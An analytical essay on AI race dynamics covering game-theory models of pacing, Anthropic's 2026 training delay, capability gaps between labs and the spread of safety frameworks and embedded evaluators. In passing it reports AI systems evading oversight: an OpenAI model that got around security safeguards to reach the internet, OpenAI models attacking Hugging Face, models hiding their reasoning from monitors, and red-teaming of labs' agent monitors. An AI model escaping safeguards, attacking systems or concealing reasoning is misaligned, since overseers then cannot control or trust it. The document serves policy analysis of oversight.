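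In the middle case, people can disagree about whether the same delay was worthwhile because its value depends on what the follower does next. The leader slows down to match the progress of safety research, and the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, the danger is over. If it races on, the leader has gained only a short safe period and lost its advantage. In one numerical example, slowing down against a rival that never stops racing lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximizing firm race. A company that also cared about the deaths of people who are not its customers would probably accept that loss. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that counting any social losses would make slowing down easier.

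In this model, a careful developer that has fallen behind does not directly make anyone safer by slowing down, because only the more capable firm's systems create danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that the follower has a reason to keep racing until it catches up, since the leader is less willing to stop and wait for a slower follower. Their results are more encouraging than Gan's for a follower that does safety research. Faster progress on safety makes pacing possible in more situations, though it never rules out a race, whereas in Gan's model better safety research makes everyone speed up. Nobody knows which reaction would dominate in practice, and the answer matters a good deal for whether a follower can reduce risk by publishing safety research.

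*Racing to the Precipice* and the newer model also disagree about secrecy. In the newer model, a firm that can keep a new AI model internal for a while can build a larger lead before its rival finds out, so cheating on a mutual slowdown becomes more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, the slowdown survives only if that delay is short enough. Better information about rivals therefore makes the race safer, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes the race more dangerous. A firm in the newer model can respond to cheating by racing too, and this prospect discourages both firms from cheating. Teams in the earlier model decide only once, so they can't retaliate. AI companies make decisions continually, so the newer result seems more relevant. It is also a good argument for letting outsiders inspect unreleased AI models.

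Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that one developer's restraint would change only who wins. A developer that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway if its rival's system fails, and gets almost nothing if the rival succeeds. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to go first, and both go ahead.

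This depends heavily on the second developer getting almost nothing, which may be true of a race between hostile states but doesn't describe AI companies well so far. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will fail to deter the race. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The delay didn't end the race, but it shows that a warning did change what a leading developer did.

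### Anthropic's measures of November 30, 2026

Anthropic was at the frontier when it announced three measures of its own. They are a mild version of the restraint in these models:

1. **A delay in training.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.
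2. **A waiting period.** For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This is an experiment.
3. **Moving staff.** Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mainly from teams that train and run the models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

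*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular security incident or concern prompted the delay. Amodei considered it a serious sacrifice, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

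The AI Futures Project modeled how much later dangerous AI would arrive as a result. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every frontier developer | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

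The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A six-week delay can have so little effect because Anthropic did not stop its other research, and other developers haven't stopped either. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better training run for January. By this estimate, the training delay that attracted the headlines matters less than the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic keeps the wait when the race is closest. Because the wait is an experiment, Anthropic could easily end it.

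These estimates measure only time, but there are other benefits. If the new model's weights are harder to steal, fewer people will be able to run it without safeguards, even if it arrives on the original date. The staff moves could also matter more than either delay, because moving more than 100 people from improving models to making them safer both slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work. No comparable estimate exists for that effect.

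### How critics and defenders read the measures

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days per generation of Claude would gain Anthropic at most 84 days, if six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where the company can no longer stop its AI. He finds this close to useless when the company could instead abandon the project. The 84-day figure is generous to Anthropic, since it is correct only if nothing progresses during each wait. The AI Futures Project's estimates come to at most about a third of that.

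Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He argues that a developer on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. This is clearly right if each company's risk adds to the total, because a company that stops removes its own share. It is less clear if the risk depends only on which company reaches advanced AI first, and a more careless one would take its place. His principle would then require the company to stop even though stopping raises the chance of a catastrophe. Some people do think that a company's duty not to cause a disaster is stronger than its duty to prevent somebody else's, but that argument is not about total risk.

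On the other side, the commenter RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, points out that the measures are costly and go beyond a delay. He thinks stopping alone is a bad bet for anyone who believes things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. He suggests that the best speed is neither too fast nor slower than everyone else.

On those numbers, a short delay is much easier to defend than a full stop, even for someone who believes in leading. Suppose three developers are level, only the first to arrive matters, and a head start affects the odds as it does in Gan's model. If Anthropic really arrived six weeks later, its chance of being first would fall from 33.3% to about 31%. To keep total risk from rising, it would need to use the six weeks to lower its own risk from 20% to about 18.5%. That seems a modest goal for a company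 that had just reassigned its staff to alignment and security. If the delay really set Anthropic back only two or three days, almost any improvement in safety would justify it. Stopping altogether would raise the total risk from 33% to 40%, and Anthropic would have to make up the difference through its influence on others.

Amodei's own justification differs somewhat from this defense. In his essay, he denies that the race to the top is a contest to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He thinks the delay is valuable mainly if competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to do the same, and less for its effect on Anthropic's own model. But he also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he relies on a first-to-arrive argument when the competitor is a state rather than another American company.

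OpenAI's early response is hard to interpret. Lotz reports that later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Industry-wide proposals require little of OpenAI until other companies accept them. Its training delay in September was a greater sacrifice, but it came before Anthropic's, so Anthropic's example can't have caused it. In Gan's main calculation, a small amount of restraint leaves rivals' speed almost unchanged, and OpenAI's response doesn't contradict that yet.

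Anthropic may also have given up very little by delaying. Another commenter wondered whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. A third replied that lying about such a public promise would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. The threat of whistleblowing offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a delay that happened to be convenient. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's computing schedule could probably determine how much it gave up.

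### What the share price shows

Investors responded by pushing Anthropic's shares up 15.86% on November 30. The shares ended the day at $106.45, their highest close since the company went public eleven days earlier, and the company's market value rose by $190 billion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). This gain alone is not enough to conclude that the market rewards restraint or that delaying for safety can make a company more valuable.

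But other things could also have moved the shares that day. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and AI stocks rose generally, with Alphabet up 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in cybersecurity companies jumped. 정 mentions the view that the safety measures increased confidence in Anthropic, but one day's prices aren't enough to separate that from the other causes.

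If investors had thought that Anthropic would lose its lead because of the delay, and that the lead was worth anywhere near as much as the prize in Gan's model, the price should have fallen noticeably after the announcement. It rose, so they more likely agreed with the AI Futures Project that Anthropic would lose almost no time.

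## How far behind a developer can fall and still matter

What a careful company can still do after losing the lead depends largely on how far behind it is. Its researchers can study most of the problems the leader faces if its best model is three months behind, but probably not if it is three years behind. A six-week delay is short compared with most of the gaps between AI developers.

### The gaps in 2026

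OpenAI and Anthropic were close together for much of the year. In the scores Epoch AI used for a September analysis, Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 and OpenAI's best, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, each with a margin of error of about three points. Google nearly caught up in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

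Other developers were several months behind. The table uses Epoch's September data, which runs to mid-August, and measures each lag from the release of the first model, from any company, that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Lag at release | Points behind Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 months | 5.4 |
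| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 months | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 months | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 months | 7.3 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.2 months | 12.3 |

The best Chinese model scored slightly higher than the best from xAI or Meta, so the American lead belongs to only two or three companies. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Amodei gave a similar range in November, writing in the passage StanislavKrym quotes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

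The answer also depends on who does the testing, which put China either five or eight months behind in one week of April. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Epoch's scores imply a similar lag for DeepSeek V4, but Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days earlier, scored higher and was only five months behind.

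The same month, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. A percentage is hard to interpret on a scale with no natural zero, so a small one may not mean near parity. Epoch, for example, defines its own scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, every gap in points would be the same, but every gap in percent would be about three times as large.

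In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap with the leaders. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months. Both reports may have been right at the time, because the leaders' scores rose quickly in between.

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, matters because it shows what researchers can study without anyone's permission. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. The four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the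 lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones.

### Converting time into capability

The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-week delay costs about 1.6 points, and a five-point gap is worth a little over four months:

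*points = 14 × months ÷ 12*

A loss of 1.6 points is well inside the margin of error for a single model, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell from the scores alone whether its delay had set it back.

Converting points to months assumes a steady pace, but the pace has changed before. The top score rose by only 6 points a year before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, a five-point gap would have represented ten months. The pace may have increased again. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line for that week was at 168, and 174 was at the very top of the range Epoch expected for the next leading model. One model does not establish a new trend, but if progress has sped up, the same gap in points now represents less time.

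Epoch also recalculates old scores as new test results arrive. On an earlier version of the scores, Anthropic passed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro twelve weeks later, with Claude Opus 4.8. On the September version, Opus 4.8 fell just short, and Anthropic did not pass GPT-5.4 Pro until Fable 5, almost fourteen weeks after OpenAI's model. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee compared it with its competitors and 169 by late October. That three-point change, which involved no new training, equals about eleven weeks on the trend.

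A more serious problem for assessing catastrophic risk is that the index averages many skills into one number. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, against 171 for the leaders. At the general rate of 14 points a year, that gap would mean a lag of more than nine months. But the leading closed models had been at GLM-5.3's level only six or seven months earlier, because cybersecurity scores had been rising faster than overall scores.

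A general score can leave out large gaps in specific skills. Kimi K3 was less than five months behind on Epoch's index, but it did far worse than the most capable models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Models tried to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of success, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

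Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A careless follower can therefore still add to the danger, even though its models can't do the worst things that the leaders' models can.

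Test scores may also understate the gap in useful work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that none of the models reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those.

### How followers catch up

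A follower can usually reach a given level with fewer resources than the leader used, because it knows the level can be reached and often knows roughly how. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after OpenAI released it. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power, though Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which outscored them. DeepSeek also made R1's weights public, making it easier for everyone else to follow.

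Distillation is a more direct shortcut, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it some of the benefit of the leader's research without doing that research. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that a US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government was accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, so it had a reason to emphasize distillation's role.

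Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse in cybersecurity than in general, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. A competitor that copies answers from the American models on public sale may see few complete attacks, because those models have safeguards. If so, safeguards against misuse also make the most dangerous skills harder to copy.

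A careful American developer could not rely much on distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones, and a company that sells itself on trust would have a lot to lose by breaking those terms. Distillation may also be getting harder for everyone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder for Chinese companies and that those companies have started to fall behind as a result.

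Meta is an example of a rich developer that fell behind and partly caught up. In April 2025 its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 11.6 points behind the leader. Meta then recruited heavily from competitors and spent a great deal on data centers. A year later its next model in Epoch's data, Muse Spark, was 6 points behind, so Meta had closed about half the gap while the leaders kept improving. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new staff, the new chips or the switch to reasoning models, which other companies had already shown to work. By August 2026 Meta was 7.3 points behind, so it seems to have stopped gaining.

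Google caught up faster. Its best recent model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 the following month. At the trend rate, a nine-point gain would take almost eight months. The comparison somewhat overstates Google's progress, because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line. But a company with Google's researchers and chips can evidently catch up after half a year well behind. A careful developer without comparable resources should not expect to do the same.

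### What makes a gap grow

Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap in capability even if the lag in time stayed the same. Suppose a follower is four months behind and each company's speed depends only on how good its own models are. Better AI speeds up the leader first and the follower by the same amount four months later, so the lag stays at four months however fast progress becomes. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points. If the pace quadrupled, the gap would be 18.7 points, nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out more than thirteen months apart.

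A lag that is harmless today could become disabling without getting any longer. The lag would grow only if the leader gained something the follower never gets, such as enough extra revenue to buy most of the available chips.

The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed, even within one company. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported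 an interview in which the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

The October finding deserves more weight because it comes with measurements, while the head of an AI lab has commercial reasons to describe its progress as self-reinforcing. But the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If each new point is harder to gain than the last, steady progress might already depend on growing help from AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant any use of AI in building its successors, including the code it writes. On either reading, a follower should plan for the possibility that the same lag will soon put it at a greater disadvantage than it does now.

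A leader can also lengthen the lag by keeping its best models to itself. Competitors can't distill a model they can't use, and they may not find out that a technique works until months after the leader does. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimate of the lag for open-weight models may be too low. Even a limited release has some of this effect. Google, for example, gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, about two weeks before everyone else.

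Lost revenue matters less than one might expect, at least for a company with modest costs. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), which is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about seven months behind the frontier. Investors did not seem to mind that it was trailing: the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January to $65 billion in mid-July. Z.ai shows that a follower can keep a fairly steady distance on a small budget, as long as it can learn from the companies ahead. (Anthropic's spending commitments would make it hard to do the same.)

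### Safety research on weaker models

Many known safety problems appear even in quite small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

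Almost any developer could afford to study models of that size and to rent better research agents than its own for as long as the leaders sell them. On this evidence, a company that has fallen well behind can still do useful work on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

It is much easier to reduce a failure when a test shows whether each attempt worked. A method that makes a small model more honest still has to be tested on a large one, which may be able to deceive people in ways the small one can't. Only a company or institute with access to the large model can run that test.

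Hidden reasoning is one problem that weaker models may not have. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A follower whose models still write out most of their reasoning would have trouble studying this. Similarly, a company whose best model resembled Kimi K3 could learn little about preventing a model from taking over a computer through a flaw in Chrome, because its own model would never have managed it.

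Even a follower that can study a problem may find the answer late. Suppose a new failure first appears in models at a certain capability level, the follower reaches that level six months after the leader, and its researchers need three months to find a remedy. By then the leader has had the problem for nine months and advanced 10.5 points, and the remedy may no longer work. Researchers with access to the leader's model from the start could have found the remedy in three months, when the leader had advanced 3.5 points. If progress were four times as fast, the leader would have advanced 42 points in the first case and 14 in the second. But if the failure already exists in small models, a follower can finish the research before the leader needs it.

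A developer's own models probably stop being much use for safety research at roughly the point where they become weaker than the best open-weight models, because anyone can download those and do much of the same work on them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot had scheduled for open release by late July 2026, narrowly outscored everything from xAI and Meta that summer. A company that builds its own model still has some advantages, since it knows what went into the training data and can watch a fault develop during training. But if it only needs a capable model to study, a developer more than about half a year behind the leaders is spending a lot of money on something it could download for free.

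### Studying the frontier without building it

Outside evaluators avoid the lag by studying other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do not compete at the frontier, yet they tested the leading American models with system safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer can't run such tests, and a competitor probably couldn't either. The two evaluators published their first results on Kimi K3 one week after its release.

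Outsiders have also tested Gemini 4 Argon for the risk that it could help people make chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

This weakens the claim that a safety-minded organization has to build frontier models to understand them. If the main purpose of staying near the front is to find out what the newest systems do, a small institute with good access can do that sooner than a company six months behind, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But that access usually depends on the leader. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to some of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark. An evaluator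 that sees only a finished model also can't tell how training produced a fault.

A leading developer may prefer to have its models evaluated by a government institute or a nonprofit rather than by a careful developer that has lost the lead. The careful developer has experienced researchers and knows how companies build such models, but the leader has good reason to worry that a competitor would use what it learned to catch up. The careful developer's remaining advantage is that it can train models. Once an evaluator has described a fault, the developer can try different ways of training it out of its own models, provided that they are capable enough to have the fault.

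## Whether safety practices spread from one AI company to others

A leading AI company that won't show its models to a competitor may still copy what the competitor does in public. A race to the top is supposed to work this way, because the companies compete for staff, customers and reputation. In the three years since Anthropic published its first safety framework, AI companies have fairly often copied one another's safety documents and promises. It is less clear whether they have copied one another's conduct, and one practice that spread makes safeguards easier to relax.

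### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for catastrophic risks and which safeguards it will use. Williams and Freund credit Anthropic with the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. After the policy's first year, Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to offer an example that might inspire others.

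| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy. A week later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a general description of such policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit |
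| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, 17 months after Anthropic |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on safety and security |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |

The deadline set in Seoul explains the timing of the later safety policies better than Anthropic's influence does, so the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic caused them. The policies were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and a list that METR published that month already included Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. If those companies had mainly been responding to Anthropic, they would probably have published at more scattered dates, some of them much earlier.

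OpenAI is a more plausible case of imitation, since it published its framework within three months of Anthropic's and had no such deadline. But METR had been developing the same idea and proposing it to companies during 2023, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit that November. OpenAI might well have written a framework without Anthropic's example.

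Anthropic probably had more influence on what the later frameworks contained. Williams and Freund say many companies modeled theirs on its policy. A company with a deadline to write a framework will naturally look at an existing one, and so will a government deciding what to ask for.

### From company policy to law

Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report regularly on catastrophic risk. These reports appear to cover much of the same material as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

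This is decent evidence that voluntary practices can help lead to laws. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, says policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice can be followed without slowing the industry. They find it much easier to require something developers already do.

The laws also apply to companies that would not have followed anyone's example. Meta declined to sign the EU's code in July 2025, but it can't opt out of a California statute.

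However, legislators mostly adopted the least demanding part of the frameworks. Karnofsky doesn't think any regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. SB 53 gives companies a lot of freedom over what their frameworks contain. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent this. Anthropic had already written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations.

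### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, spread much faster, at least as a promise. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and on September 12 Altman promised evaluators the same "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto their reports.

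The lack of a veto is new. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They had arranged the review under the old terms, which gave Anthropic the right to block it or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers had to trust METR's statement about that, and Anthropic might have blocked or cut a less favorable review.

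OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of these organizations have described their terms in some detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
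|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| **Who controls further access** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
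| **Limits on publishing** | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The last restriction on Transluce is serious because its staff will examine at least one internal model, the kind the public knows least about. OpenAI's board safety committee will get the full findings, but nobody outside the company will.

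Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed really able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to work more closely with the organizations. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

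Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public will learn little from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work but is still glad that it is happening.

### Whether OpenAI was imitating Anthropic

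Three events could explain what OpenAI did: its own models' attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's pledge in September, and the White House Accord, which the leading companies signed on September 29.

The dates help somewhat in working out what prompted Altman's promise. It came before the Accord, so the Accord can't have prompted it unless OpenAI already knew what the Accord would contain. The attack came first and surely made OpenAI more willing, but two months passed without a promise of this kind. Altman then made one in the same month as Amodei and in nearly the same words. It seems likely that Anthropic's pledge determined the timing and wording, while the attack made refusing embarrassing.

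OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic's promise closely but followed its practice only loosely. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He reads this as a retreat from that promise to the weaker commitments in the Accord, though he hopes he is wrong.

Anthropic's version has critics too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also works from a research center that hosts some AI company employees, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at the companies, which might require an accountant to decline an audit.

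The objection about authority seems right, and only a law would fully answer it. The worry about independence fits less well with METR's work so far. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

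The correction is small, but the number is very important, and METR's friends at Anthropic probably didn't welcome the change. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Even so, an outsider read the private version and told people how it differed from the public one, and embedded evaluators are meant to do this.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Gan describes it as having four layers of safety controls and audits but no penalties. Anthropic says the signatories also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

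In December, Reuters reported the first deadlines (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors will presumably apply, are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

Meta was slow to follow Anthropic in publishing a framework, but it promised outside audits in the same month that Amodei called for embedded evaluators. A request from the president evidently works faster than a competitor's example, though signing is easy when there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Meta's and xAI's actions by the deadline will be more informative than the Accord itself, because neither company has been quick to adopt safety practices. If they hire serious auditors and give them real access, the Accord will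 have changed their practices in a way that Anthropic's example alone did not.

Judging from the announcement, an audit in which an accounting firm checks only whether a safety team exists would also meet the deadline. The history of the frameworks shows the same gap between what companies write and what they do.

### Whether conduct changed along with the documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D. All five had published a safety framework by then. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, failed. No company got above a D for planning against existential risk.

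Companies with frameworks did better than companies without them, but partly because the institute gave credit for having one. The differences among the five are more informative, since Meta had adopted the same kind of document as Anthropic and still did far worse.

Assessments in 2026 tested companies' practices more directly. METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and reported in March that it had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with help from Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies therefore had monitoring systems in place as well as policies about monitoring. The results can't show which company's monitoring was better, because the evaluators tested different things.

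Outside review has also changed what a company publishes. METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, then issued a second version of the assessment in anticipation of changes Anthropic planned to make. As of March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave structured explanations for its decisions to go ahead, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

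A framework may change conduct inside the company that writes it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without its framework. This required many teams to cooperate, and they did so partly because the company had publicly said it would do this. He is not sure that the result justified all the effort. Anthropic has admitted to breaking its own rules in small ways. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

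The best evidence that copied policies change conduct comes from OpenAI, which slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had published a policy built on such thresholds three months before OpenAI did. If Anthropic's policy contributed to OpenAI's framework, it also helped slow the leading competitor nearly three years later.

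That causal chain is long, and several of its steps are doubtful. OpenAI might have written the same thresholds anyway, and a company whose models had attacked another business a month earlier had many other reasons to be careful. But unlike publishing a framework, delaying costs money, so this one case deserves more weight than several frameworks.

### Permission to relax

Companies have also copied, or separately arrived at, clauses that let them take fewer safety precautions if a competitor takes fewer. METR's 2023 description of scaling policies suggested such a clause. It would let a company continue development despite the danger if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other remedies, as long as it told its staff, board and the government that it was no longer acting safely.

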